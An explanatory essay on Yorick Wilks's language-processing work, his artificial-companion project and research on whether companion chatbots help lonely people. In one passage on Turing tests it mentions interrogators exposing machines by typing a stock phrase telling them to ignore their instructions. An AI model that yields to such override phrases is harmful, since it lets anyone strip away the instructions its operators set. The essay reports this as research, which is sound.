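# Yorick Wilks on artificial companions and whether AI is dangerous

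## Wilks's career and his record in judging AI progress

Yorick Wilks (1939–2023) was a British computer scientist and a pioneer of natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. In the last two decades of his life, he argued that people would come to live with artificial companions, software agents that each talk with one person over many years, know that person's life and serve their interests. In 2017 and 2019, he also argued that a hostile superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds across many domains) was highly unlikely, and that the real dangers of AI were more ordinary. Both views depend on judging what AI methods can do, which Wilks had been doing since the early 1960s.

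Wilks came to computing through philosophy. His tutor at Cambridge was Margaret Masterman, a former student of Ludwig Wittgenstein who ran a small private laboratory, the Cambridge Language Research Unit, mostly on military and intelligence money. Masterman hired him when he graduated in 1962, according to *Obituary* (Tait, Gaizauskas and Bontcheva, 2023). The unit worked on machine translation but had almost no computing equipment. In an interview for Archives of IT, *Yorick Wilks* (2019), he recalled analysing sentences on a machine for sorting punched cards. So he left for California in the mid-1960s, and by 1967 he had a program in Santa Monica that read paragraphs of English and worked out the sense of each ambiguous word (Wilks, 1976).

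From there he went to John McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford, to Switzerland in 1974, to Edinburgh in 1975 and to the University of Essex in 1976, where he became professor of linguistics. According to the University of Sheffield's *In Memoriam*, he moved to New Mexico State University in 1985 to head a new computing laboratory, then to Sheffield in 1993, where he founded a language-processing group that grew to more than 50 people. He then moved to the Oxford Internet Institute, founded the COMPANIONS project with European Union funding, and in 2010 took another post at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. At the end of the 2010s he gave public lectures on AI at Gresham College in London and published a popular book on the subject.

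At 79, Wilks credited himself with three reasonably good ideas: preference semantics, models of belief, and the artificial companion. He thought he had lacked the stamina to see any of them through.

### Preference semantics

To interpret "The Pole answered", a computer has to determine whether "Pole" means a person from Poland or a long stick. Wilks's program took its input in capitals, so the capital P was no help. In preference semantics, every sense of every word has a hand-written entry, and the entries for verbs and adjectives specify which kinds of things they preferably go with. The entry for "answer" specifies a preference for a human subject. Only the person satisfies that preference, so the program picks that sense.

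Linguists such as Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz treated conditions of this kind as restrictions, so a sentence that broke one was ill-formed. Wilks thought that absurd, because people break them all the time and understand each other perfectly well, so he treated them as preferences. "The machine answered with a low whine" goes against the preference for a human answerer, but the program accepts it because no other reading fits better. It accepts metaphors for the same reason.

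*An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* (Wilks 1975) shows the counting on a longer sentence, "The big policeman interrogated the crook." "Crook" can mean a criminal or a shepherd's staff. Wilks wrote his entries in a vocabulary of 70 primitive elements, such as MAN, THING and FORCE, and the program first looks for a basic pattern of agent, action and object. Both readings fit one, since a human can compel either a human or a thing. The program then counts satisfied preferences. "Big" prefers a physical object and "interrogate" prefers a human agent, and the policeman satisfies both preferences in either reading. "Interrogate" also prefers a human object, and only the criminal is human. The program therefore chooses the criminal reading, which satisfies three preferences, over the staff reading, which satisfies two.

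He tested all this by translating into French, because anyone who reads French can judge the output without knowing how the program works. Each word sense carried its French equivalents and rules for the construction around it. Given a paragraph in which John drinks wine out of a glass, drinks out of despair and throws the glasses out of the window, the program produced "dans un verre", "par désespoir" and "par la fenêtre". Preferences alone could not resolve some pronouns. If soldiers fire at women and several of them fall, French requires a gender for "them", but both soldiers and women can fall. For such cases Wilks added rough common-sense rules, such as that a creature struck by something tends to fall down.

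The program had a vocabulary of about 600 words, and somebody had to write every entry. The 1975 paper gives examples of the program's output but no error rate. The method was elegant, but nobody knew whether it would work with a larger vocabulary.

### Eurotra and information extraction

Over much of the rest of his career, Wilks found that cruder methods improved. In the late 1970s he joined the planning of Eurotra, the European Commission's attempt to build its own translation system. The Commission already had one, SYSTRAN, which the American defence establishment had paid for so that its scientists could read Russian research. SYSTRAN was old and much patched, and ran on large dictionaries and rules that people had added by hand over many years. The Europeans thought they could do better with a proper theory of language.

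Wilks said in the Archives of IT interview that Eurotra cost about 70 million euros and translated about 26 sentences. He blamed the failure on bad management and a wrong theory, which the French participants controlled and the British could not change. The only real benefit he saw was that the project trained a generation of European computational linguists.

Brian Oakley, who had led an outside evaluation of SYSTRAN for the Commission, reviewed Eurotra after it closed. *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason* (Oakley, 1995) confirms that Eurotra had promised an operational prototype and never built one. Like Wilks, Oakley counts the research community as its main achievement. His diagnosis is a little different from Wilks's, in that he thinks the participants put too much effort into grammar, very little into dictionaries and none into corpora (large collections of real text). SYSTRAN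 remained competitive with more modern rivals because of the years of work in its dictionaries.

Wilks's figure for the cost is harder to confirm. The original budget was 16 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) plus roughly 10 million from national governments, and Joscelyne (1991), in *Eurotra Continues*, reported another 10 million for 1991 and 1992. These sums total about half of Wilks's figure, though they may not cover all the spending. His memory is the only source for the 26 sentences and for his claim that he moved to New Mexico in 1985 partly because he could see the crash coming.

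In New Mexico, Wilks's laboratory won early American defence funding for information extraction, which means picking set kinds of fact out of text without analysing its full meaning. A program might go through business news and note only who bought which company, and for how much. The method worked, and Wilks admitted that this "went against all I had believed". He compared it to a cocktail party, where a guest half-listens over the noise and still follows nearly everything, because people mostly say what one expects. He never gave up the view that some tasks need deep analysis, but he came to think there were fewer of them than he had supposed. At Sheffield, he and his colleagues put information extraction at the core of GATE, a free language-processing toolkit that thousands of people have downloaded.

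### The Loebner Prize and the Turing test

The same thing happened next with conversation. Wilks had spent years on belief models, a program's representations of what another person believes, on the theory that nobody can interpret a speaker without one. These models were complex and very hard to run. Then David Levy, a chess master who had turned to conversational software, offered the Sheffield group money to win the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges typed to several unseen partners and tried to tell the programs from the people. In 1997 the partners were five programs and one person, according to Salon's *Machine Language* (1997) by Tracy Quan, one of the judges. First prize was $2,000 and a bronze medal.

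The Sheffield entry, CONVERSE, won. It played Catherine, a 26-year-old British magazine editor living in New York. Wilks and Catizone explain in *Human-Computer Conversation* that they built it on hunches rather than a research theory. The main hunch was that if a program keeps control of the conversation and is interesting enough, the human plays along and has fewer chances to ask the question that would expose it. They took the idea from PARRY, a program of the early 1970s that used about 6,000 stored patterns to imitate a paranoid patient and always seemed to have something it wanted to talk about.

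Catherine therefore had scripts on some 80 topics, and her remarks ended in a question wherever possible. The program, which was larger than any earlier entry, also used a database of facts about her life, a thesaurus, a large dictionary of proper names and a parser trained on text statistics. It stored what the judge told it, and Wilks remembered it catching people who changed their story.

The team also used tricks. Catherine made spelling mistakes, and she was British partly so that New York judges would attribute her oddities to her nationality. The night before the contest, the team loaded her with the news that the comedian Ellen DeGeneres and her partner had been at a White House party with Bill Clinton. Wilks also listed slow typing among the tricks, although he and Catizone had written earlier that the contest's rules controlled typing speed. In the ten minutes of transcript they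 printed, Catherine opens with the White House story, and the judge follows her onto the subject of Clinton's scandals and never asks her a question.

Winning the contest persuaded Wilks that much ordinary conversation doesn't require a model of what the other person believes, though he still held that understanding someone well does. He and Catizone also valued the contest because it forced researchers to build programs that could sustain an open conversation, which most of the theoretical systems of the previous 25 years could not. They were cautious about treating the test as proof. They called it striking that psychiatrists had once failed to tell PARRY's remarks from those of real patients, but noted that such results are never statistically watertight, since judges who are merely guessing will pass anything.

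Nearly three decades later, Jones and Bergen (2025) addressed that difficulty directly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran 1,023 five-minute games in which an interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time and then had to say which was the person. To check whether interrogators were guessing, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, so they were not choosing at random. They took GPT-4.5, a large language model from OpenAI, for the human in 73% of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%.

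The methods resembled those used in Sheffield. The researchers delayed the machine's replies according to their length, supplied it with recent news, and gave it the character of an introverted young person who used slang. Without the character, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%. The interrogators behaved much like Catherine's judge, which fits the cocktail party theory rather well. They made small talk in 61% of games, probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and mostly explained their verdicts by style and conversational flow.

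Critics say five minutes is too short. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and in 37 games only one participant mistook the machine for the person. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which was already old when they published the latest version of the study in August 2026. They also report a follow-up by Jones and Bergen with 15-minute games, in which interrogators identified the human only 41% of the time against the newer GPT-5. More time seems to reduce the machine's advantage without removing it, at least up to 15 minutes.

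Another objection concerns the score itself. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), discussing an earlier test by the same pair, points out that a perfect imitation of a person should win only half its games. A rate of 73% means that the machine matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did, which is an odd kind of success and the kind Catherine was built to achieve.

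### The 2019 forecast about deep learning

By 2019, Wilks had several times seen large stores of data and fairly simple methods outperform careful theory. In the 1990s his own team's slogan for CONVERSE had been "big data, small program". Yet when the Archives of IT interviewer asked about the next ten years, he said that AI would sooner or later have to go back to methods that try to mimic how people do things. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had made great advances, he said, "but it's narrow and it's fragile", and data by itself "tells you nothing".

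His example came from a lecture by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks asked an Oxford audience whether they knew what steampunk was, and most did not. He showed them six pictures of people in steampunk dress, a sort of Victorian science-fiction costume, and six of people dressed otherwise. When he then showed six new pictures and asked which were steampunk, the audience sorted them at once. Brooks said a deep learning system would need a million pictures, or ten million, to do the same.

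The example conflates the number of examples a trained system needs to learn something new with the amount of data used to train it in the first place, two quantities that have since diverged. Brooks was comparing an audience that needed twelve pictures, after decades of looking at clothes, machinery and costume dramas, with a network that had no prior training.

The forecast has failed on new tasks. A user can now put a few worked examples, or just a description of the task, into a language model's prompt, and the model will usually do the task without further training. The jump from 36% to 73% in the Turing test is an example of the second method, since the researchers changed only the instructions. Wilks still has a point about training data. Developers train these models on trillions of words, thousands of times more than anyone hears while growing up, and how people learn from so little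 is still poorly understood.

"Narrow" has held up worst of his words. The systems that hold these conversations also translate, write software and prove theorems, and their makers did not build a separate program for each task. "Fragile" has held up better, because in the games that Jones and Bergen ran, the most successful interrogators said something bizarre or typed a stock phrase telling the machine to ignore its instructions, though few interrogators thought to try this.

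The return to more human methods has not happened in the form Wilks had in mind. Nobody wrote a dictionary of word senses for GPT-4.5, or a set of rules about what falls down when struck. John Tait, a computational linguist who took his doctoral topic from an unpublished paper by Wilks, still sees a line of descent from Wilks's work. Tait (2023), in *Obituary*, argues that every probabilistic language system develops Wilks's idea of preference, because it picks a likelier reading over a less likely one. He also surmises that deep learning systems work out for themselves a hidden code of meaning like the one Wilks tried to write by hand. The resemblance is real but loose, since choosing the best of several candidates is a very general idea, and the techniques for training networks came from elsewhere. Wilks might also have resisted the comparison, since in 1975 he insisted that his method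 was not probabilistic and that what a speaker meant by a sentence was "a clear, and not merely a likelihood, matter".

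## What Wilks meant by an artificial companion, and what his project built

The idea of the artificial companion grew out of CONVERSE, the program that won Wilks's team the Loebner Prize. CONVERSE talked to strangers for a few minutes and pretended to be a person. Wilks wanted a program that would talk with the same person for years without pretending to be human.

In *Making Information Personal*, a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2018) listed five features that distinguish a companion. It has no overriding task, so its conversation is never complete, although it may do particular jobs. It can keep the conversation going over a long period, ideally the user's whole life. It belongs to one principal user, knows a great deal about that person and serves their interests, and in principle it could hold all the information associated with a life. It forms some kind of relationship with the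 user, if appropriate, including aspects that people associate with emotion. It can use the internet to look up general facts and whatever the user has left there.

A companion has no overriding task, unlike the talking systems that book train or plane tickets, which are finished once the customer has a ticket. Wilks called Siri and Alexa the first commercial attempts at companions, but he classed them as chatbots with better techniques. In his view, they could answer questions from the web but had no memory or real knowledge of their owners, and they started over with every new input. This was a little harsh, since Siri could already learn which of its owner's contacts was his mother, but neither product could continue a conversation from the week before.

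Wilks didn't much mind what a companion looked like, but he preferred something like a furry handbag, warm, light and chatty, with no face and probably no screen. An old person would keep it on the sofa. It would deal with letters from the council, pay bills, arrange the nurse's visits, check that its owner had taken the day's pills and explain the plot of a television serial. He thought many old people couldn't use the internet because they could not cope with the buttons, and that a companion could use it for them. For a child he imagined a backpack, hard to take off, that always tracked where the child was, helped with crossing roads and practised elementary French on the way to school. Travellers would have a dragoman, named after the interpreter-guides of the Ottoman Empire, which would translate, pick out the best sights and chat with the foreigners they met, and even exchange pictures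 of the children.

### Putting a life in order

The most ambitious job he had in mind was autobiography. Old people spend a lot of time sorting photographs, which Wilks saw as an attempt to make sense of their lives. But even people with good memories lose track of the order of events. One of his examples was a man who knows he married Lily before Susan but can't say which of them he was married to when his father died.

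In another, a man knows that his brother's children were born after his own marriage and before his wife died, but not in what order they were born. Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben. The marriage, the two births and the death could in principle have happened in 24 different orders. The man's statement puts the marriage before each birth and each birth before the death, which gives the order of four of the six pairs of events. From these, a program can derive what is obvious to a person, that the marriage came before the death. Only the order of the two births is still unknown, so two of the 24 orders remain possible.

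Mathematicians call this a partial order, because some pairs of events have a known order and others don't. Three children would leave six possible birth orders, and five would leave 120. If the man says he retired after his wife's death, the program can infer that both children were born before he retired. If he says only that he moved house some time after the wedding, the move could fall anywhere among the later events. If he later says that Ben was born after the funeral, this contradicts the earlier order, so the program can tell that one of the statements is wrong and ask about it. A good companion would also notice that it doesn't know which child was born first, and ask whether there is a photograph that would settle it, such as one of Ann holding the newborn Ben.

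### The COMPANIONS project

Wilks got the chance to build all this in the COMPANIONS project, which ran from November 2006 to October 2010, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Companions* page. *Virtual companions making interaction more social*, an article in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, puts the funding at more than 10 million euros. Sheffield coordinated researchers and companies from seven European countries and the United States, and the University of Oxford's *COMPANIONS* page counts 14 partners. In 2019 Wilks remembered about twelve sites and 15 million euros, while the biography accompanying his talk *Artificial Companions as dialogue agents* gives 15 sites and 13 million euros. The larger sums may include the partners' own money, because the European Commission often paid only part of a project's cost.

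The project's official description on CORDIS stated that the technical basis for a companion was "now in view" and that four years would be enough for a striking advance on anything then available. It also predicted that up to 40% of people in advanced societies would live alone within 20 years. Wilks told Archives of IT in an interview that the original motive was company for lonely old people, and that the standard was low because people who are lonely enough will talk to anything. By his account in the same interview, he lost the project after he crossed a senior Commission official, who threatened the university with a punishing audit unless it removed him.

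The team planned to have working prototypes within two years and then build a second round using what it had learned. Wilks, Catizone and colleagues (2010) explain in *Demonstration of a prototype for a Conversational Companion for reminiscing about images* that they wanted to avoid spending all their time on design and producing a prototype only at the end. Wilks had seen the results of that approach at Eurotra.

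### How the Senior Companion worked

The main prototype was the Senior Companion, an on-screen character that talked with its user about photographs. When the user loaded a photograph, the program found the faces in it so that it could ask about the person on the left or in the centre. The user answered aloud, and commercial dictation software turned the speech into text.

The program then applied information extraction, using the GATE toolkit from Sheffield. It searched the text for people, places, dates and family relations, with lists of about 40,000 first names and almost 800 relationships. Hand-written rules connected what it found. One rule looked for a name followed by "is my" and a relationship. If a user called John said "Mary is my sister", the rule linked "my" to John and produced the fact that Mary is John's sister. The program stored this as a triple of subject, relation and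 object, and discarded grammatical details such as which words were nouns.

About 50 further rules derived new facts from old ones. For example, if Mary is John's sister, Tom is Mary's son and John is male, then John is Tom's uncle. The program kept its facts between sessions, so it could combine today's remarks with last month's. In a sample conversation about a holiday photograph, the user says that Octavia is his daughter, and the program replies that Octavia's sister is Zoe. It had learned of another daughter, Zoe, in an earlier conversation, and it had a rule that daughters of the same parent are sisters.

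The program chose what to say next using a stack of small conversational plans, one for each topic, so the user could change the subject and the program could return to the old one afterwards. In a typical plan, the program asked who was in the picture, how the user knew them, and when and where it was taken. If the user named a place, the program could look it up on a travel website, store a sight such as the Eiffel Tower as another triple, and use it in a ready-made question asking whether the user had seen it. The program also read out news and told jokes from the internet.

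In *The Companions paradigm as a method of eliciting and organising life data*, Wilks, Catizone and Mival describe what they wanted the memory to do. When a user mentions his friend Bill, the program brings up a photograph from 2003 and asks whether this is the same Bill. A week later, the user says another picture shows him in the pub with Bill and Bill's wife, and the program asks if this is his friend from college. They also planned for the program to apply facts about one picture to others. If the user said one photograph showed Sarah's birthday, the program could give the same label to others taken within a few minutes of it.

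It is less clear whether the Senior Companion ever produced a coherent account of a user's life. In 2010 Wilks and colleagues wrote that a coherent life narrative was the overall aim but was "not yet achieved". According to CORDIS, the finished program created a timeline of life events and special memories. Both may be right, since a timeline of dated photographs is much easier to produce than a story, and dates remove the need for most of the reasoning that made Wilks's example hard.

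### The other prototypes and the tests

The Health and Fitness Companion planned the user's exercise and meals, using stored facts about food and calories. It could appear on a screen, on a phone or as a plastic rabbit with moving ears. A Czech version tested the speech technology in another language. The most elaborate prototype was How Was Your Day, a roughly life-size talking figure that listened to people describe their working day. It estimated their mood from their voice and words, reacted quickly with expressions and short remarks, and then composed a longer speech of advice or comfort.

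In *Evaluating Human-Machine Conversation for Appropriateness*, Webb, Benyon and colleagues tested the first two prototypes on eight people, who used each for 10 to 15 minutes. The Senior Companion, which had trained on each user's voice, got between 12% and 37% of words wrong. The Health and Fitness Companion mostly got between 51% and 79% wrong. When it suggested a takeaway lunch, one user answered that this was too expensive. The program transcribed the answer as "That is too splendid" and put the takeaway in the plan.

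An annotator scored every utterance, because a companion's conversation has no task to complete and the researchers could not count successes as they would for a ticket-booking system. The program gained 2 points for an appropriate answer or question and 3 for a useful change of direction. It lost 1 point for an inappropriate remark and 2 for silence when the user deserved a reply. Twelve people then tried a second version of the Senior Companion, and its average score rose from 0.26 to 0.4 per utterance. The average length of users' utterances also rose, from 4.27 words to 6.1.

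The second version could use people's own photographs from Facebook, and when it failed to understand an answer it handed over to ALICE, a simple pattern-matching chatbot, which often found something relevant to ask. Webb and his colleagues credit ALICE with the increase in appropriate questions, though it also increased the inappropriate ones. As had happened to Wilks before, a crude method made up for the failures of a careful one, but the test can't separate ALICE's effect from that of letting people talk about their own pictures. The scoring was also generous, because the annotator judged each reply against what the program had heard and not what the user had said, so accepting the "splendid takeaway" counted as appropriate.

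*How Was Your Day?* (Benyon, Gambäck and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger trial of the program of the same name, with 84 recorded conversations involving 12 staff and students at Edinburgh Napier University. The program misrecognised 37% of words on average and took about four seconds to reply. In a separate exercise, its voice analyser correctly identified 48% of acted emotions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five categories. Most conversations followed a script, and the researchers favoured bad news, such as a rejected promotion, because the program had little to say to happy people. When participants could talk about their own day, its scores fell well below average, and it often failed to answer.

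None of these tests came close to testing the companion Wilks defined. The project was meant largely for the old, but the oldest participant was 61, and nobody lived with a prototype for weeks or months. The tests therefore didn't cover the feature that mattered most to Wilks, a relationship built on years of shared memory. Webb and colleagues wrote that any evaluation of companions must include a long-term study, but there is no sign that the project carried one out.

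The project found that people were willing to talk to a companion. In *Wizard of Oz Experiments for Companions*, Bradley, Mival and Benyon had a hidden person type the companion's side of a conversation about photographs, because the real prototypes were poor at recognising speech, understanding it and choosing a reply. The twelve users in the formal sessions chatted with little hesitation or awkwardness. Some of the people playing the companion found it hard to be interesting, which suggests that the job was difficult even for a person.

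### Sloman's objection and present systems

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, thought companions faced a more basic difficulty than speech. Wilks respected him, and told Archives of IT that Sloman had been right about the importance of emotion in AI when everybody else thought he was mad. In 2010 Sloman argued that treating companions as software rather than robots, as Wilks had done in *Introducing artificial Companions*, did not avoid the hard problems of seeing and handling things. Some of the people companions were meant to help would need advice about what to do with their hands, which devices to buy and how to use them. To give that advice, a companion with only a camera, a microphone and a screen would sometimes need the same abilities to see, reason, plan and solve problems as a useful household robot. Those abilities were far beyond the AI of the time.

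Wilks complained to Archives of IT that he sometimes couldn't work out how to open his car doors and wished he could ask the car. To explain an unfamiliar door handle or a microwave, a companion has to recognize the object and know what will happen when someone presses a button. The Senior Companion could find a face in a photograph but could see little else.

Yet in 2018 Wilks still said that most of the basic technologies, such as speech recognition, simple reasoning and memory, were in place, and that companions would arrive before long. He was right about the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later, and Thanagopal, Clowes and Ganapini (2025) describe companions built on large language models that serve as friends, confidants, coaches, therapists and romantic partners. But he left out the ability to follow open-ended conversation, which the prototypes had most obviously lacked.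 In the same lecture he said it was not yet clear whether machine learning could supply common sense. Large language models supplied much of it, and they came from deep learning, which Wilks called narrow and fragile in 2019.

Sloman was right about 2010 and about what a companion needs. Current chatbots can use a photograph of a control panel to explain which button to press, and some can do this from live video. Their developers achieved this by training them on huge quantities of text and images, without first having to build a household robot.

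Present systems do well on three features of Wilks's definition. General chatbots and companion apps such as Replika will talk about anything for as long as the user likes, so they have no overriding task. Many users feel they have a relationship with these systems. The main chatbots can also search the web, and some can operate a browser and fill in forms, which Wilks particularly wanted for people who struggle with their tax returns.

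A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends, so developers store notes or old conversations separately, and their software puts what seems relevant into the model's next prompt. OpenAI began testing such a memory in ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it to users' past conversations in general in April 2025. Anthropic and Google added similar features the same year. This approach descends, at least in spirit, from the Senior Companion's store of triples, and chatbots can now routinely remember a week later who Bill is.

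The new stores hold plain language, so they can record a quarrel or a fear as easily as the fact that the user has a sister, but the software may fail to retrieve the right note. Once the Senior Companion had the right triples, its rules would always infer that John was Tom's uncle, whereas a chatbot that misses the note may answer as if it had never heard of Tom. A current model can easily solve the puzzle of the brother's children when given all the facts. If the user mentioned them in passing over ten years, the answer depends on what the system stored and can retrieve. Wilks and colleagues had assumed that a companion would store every memory it could and forget nothing, which present systems aren't guaranteed to do.

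No one has had time to test a companion over a lifetime, since Replika opened to the public in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Developers also replace the underlying models every few months, so a user's companion can change character while keeping its notes.

The products differ most from Wilks's definition in whose interests they serve. Each account has its own memories, so in a technical sense each companion has one principal user. But Wilks told Archives of IT that neither the state nor a company would own a companion, and companies own nearly all of these products. Those companies hold the memories, decide how the companion behaves and can shut it down.

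## Whether companions are good for people: attachment, deception and personal memory

In 2007, before artificial companions were advanced enough to cause much concern, Wilks invited philosophers, psychologists and engineers to Oxford to argue over whether people should have one. The meeting led to a 24-chapter book, *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Wilks, 2010). The contributors agreed on very little. Judith Masthoff, a computer scientist who reviewed the book under the same title, was surprised to learn from its afterword that her robot vacuum cleaner counted as a companion. But the contributors identified most of the ethical problems early, and researchers now have millions of users to study.

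### Attachment and loneliness

Wilks expected people to become attached to companions because they had already become attached to much simpler things. His example was the Tamagotchi, a Japanese toy egg whose tiny screen showed a creature that pined until its owner pressed a button to feed it. Wilks said at Gresham College that sensible people rushed home to press the button and felt guilty about neglecting the creature. The Oxford Times described an elderly Japanese widow, Akino, who kissed her talking toy and felt safe when she heard it chattering in the next room. She found the toy a better remedy for loneliness than praying at her husband's shrine.

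Wilks also thought a companion would help old people live longer, since those with pets "survive far better than those without". But people in good health are more likely to keep a dog, which weakens the comparison.

Wilks didn't want companions to encourage attachment by gushing. His half-serious model was the Victorian lady's companion, an educated woman who lived with a richer one to keep her company. In *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, Wilks (2010) listed 14 qualities of the ideal one. She was polite, discreet, modest, witty, cheerful and well informed, she knew her place, and she kept her emotions firmly under control. Her looks didn't matter. A good artificial companion might simply ask its owner, "Do you want me to cheer you up or would you rather stay miserable?" Many research prototypes displayed emotion all the time, which Wilks suspected was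 a mistake. People already disliked cash machines that thanked them too often, because they knew the machine didn't mean it.

Wilks admitted that the original job could be wretched. An old slang term for a woman who did it was "toad-eater", after the quack doctor's assistant who had to swallow supposedly poisonous toads in public.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the book's opening chapter, worried about how well simple machines worked. She had left a few robot baby dolls in a nursing home, and when she came back the staff had bought 25 of them because they soothed the residents. According to Medical Xpress (2006), she said she was the only one there who was unhappy.

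Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, objected to the time that companions would take up. She used "slaves" in the title of her chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), to mean servants that people own and that nobody mistakes for persons. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she thought radio, television and computer games had already absorbed much of it. A companion would be a closer substitute for a friend than these, and an easier one, since its owner could switch it off when tired and delete its memory of anything embarrassing. Judging a particular case would require knowing how many hours a person spends with the machine, what that person would otherwise have done, and whether everyone affected is better off. Bryson accepted that isolated people might be better off with the machine, and she cited the same kind of evidence about pets as Wilks did.

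Short experiments support Wilks. Adam Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026) summarises research in which one session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Moen publishes a wellbeing app, but he also reports less favourable results.

The relief doesn't seem to build up over time. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and other psychologists divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with an AI companion the researchers had made as warm and supportive as they could, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely.

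*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. There was no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two. That could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to seek company, or that it left them missing human contact.

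Heavy use looks worse, though cause and effect are hard to separate. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they had chosen how much to use it. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more.

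Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) treats this as evidence that confiding in a machine does harm, but the finding is a correlation, and people who are already unhappy have more to confide.

The ChatGPT experiment also offers a rough test of the Victorian Companion, because the researchers randomly assigned some participants a neutral voice and others a more expressive one. Voice seemed at first to produce less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded with heavy use, especially with the neutral voice. Restraint alone therefore doesn't appear to protect people, although a neutral voice captures little of the Victorian Companion's wit and discretion.

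The best evidence for Bryson's argument comes from a study of ChatGPT users, about 84% of whom used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. During the break, many asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT.

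This is awkward for Wilks, who thought the practical jobs were the safest part of his plan. If a companion fills in the council's forms and explains the television serial, a neighbour or daughter has one less reason to call. But old people with no neighbour or daughter have less contact to lose. Wilks designed the companion for them, and none of these studies concentrated on them.

Alarm about addiction also goes beyond the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Eric Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. The studies did not show that these bonds amount to attachment in the psychological sense or to a distinct behavioural addiction.

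### Deception

Wilks said at Gresham that companions, unlike his Loebner Prize program Catherine, "will not pretend to be human at all." Bryson wanted owners to have access to a companion's program as well as its conversation, so that they would remember what it was. Kieron O'Hara, a philosopher who studies the web, argued in *Arius in Cyberspace* (O'Hara, 2010) that a companion should not hide its nature, and that one in the form of a furry handbag would be very unlikely to succeed in doing so.

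Some laws now require this honesty. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not communicating with a human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, displays a notice that the character is not a real person.

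But Tamagotchi owners knew they had bought a plastic egg, and they still felt guilty. Wilks's own best example shows that telling people the truth about a machine doesn't stop them from responding to it as if it were alive. The same thing has happened with much worse consequences. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Setzer knew the chatbot wasn't a person, and that a message above every chat reminded him that the characters' remarks were made up.

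Users are more likely to be wrong about whether the companion cares. Replika's makers have advertised it as "the AI companion who cares", a slogan that complies with every disclosure law. Turkle thought the deception lay in this appearance of caring. In the London Review of Books (2006) she described a woman in a nursing home whose son had broken off relations with her. The woman sat with Paro, a robot seal, and came to believe that it was sad too. Turkle thought the comfort such machines gave was based on a sham, because something without a life cycle can know nothing of death or pain. According to Masthoff, one person Turkle interviewed asked how anyone could discuss sibling rivalry with something that never had a mother.

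Wilks's partial answer was that dogs make excellent companions and know nothing. A dog's ignorance of sibling rivalry doesn't lead people to call its company a sham. But a dog seems pleased to see its owner, and nobody has shown that a chatbot is pleased about anything. Turkle (2007) asked whether only living creatures should provide care and companionship. That restriction seems too strict, since a person can enjoy talking to a machine without believing that it loves them. The risk comes when the person does believe it and makes decisions based on that belief, such as giving up a friend.

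The Victorian Companion addresses this problem better than it addresses loneliness. A companion that is useful, amusing and discreet, and never claims to love its owner, gives its owner fewer false beliefs, but it may be harder to sell. David Levy, who had paid for Catherine, predicted in *Falling in love with a Companion* that significant numbers of people would fall in love with software. He was right, and companies now sell romantic companions to them.

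### Who owns a companion's memory

A companion that knows its owner's whole life holds a detailed record of that person. Wilks wanted neither the state nor a company to own it, and he was uneasy about home assistants. He told Archives of IT that American hotels were putting Alexa in bedrooms, where it listened to the guests. He thought this put people on the edge of "a form of 1984". He was less worried about Britain than about China, but he expected that stricter laws would be needed everywhere.

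He overstated what Alexa did, since the device was supposed to record only after it detected its wake word. But it sometimes detected that word by mistake, and Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings and improve the software.

Wilks had identified some of the legal problems by 2010. Companies, governments, security services and researchers would want the information a companion held. The police would want it when they had a murder suspect, and courts would have to decide whether talking to one's companion counted as self-incrimination. He suggested that some people would want the law to treat the relationship like one with a priest, a doctor or a spouse, who can't always be made to give evidence.

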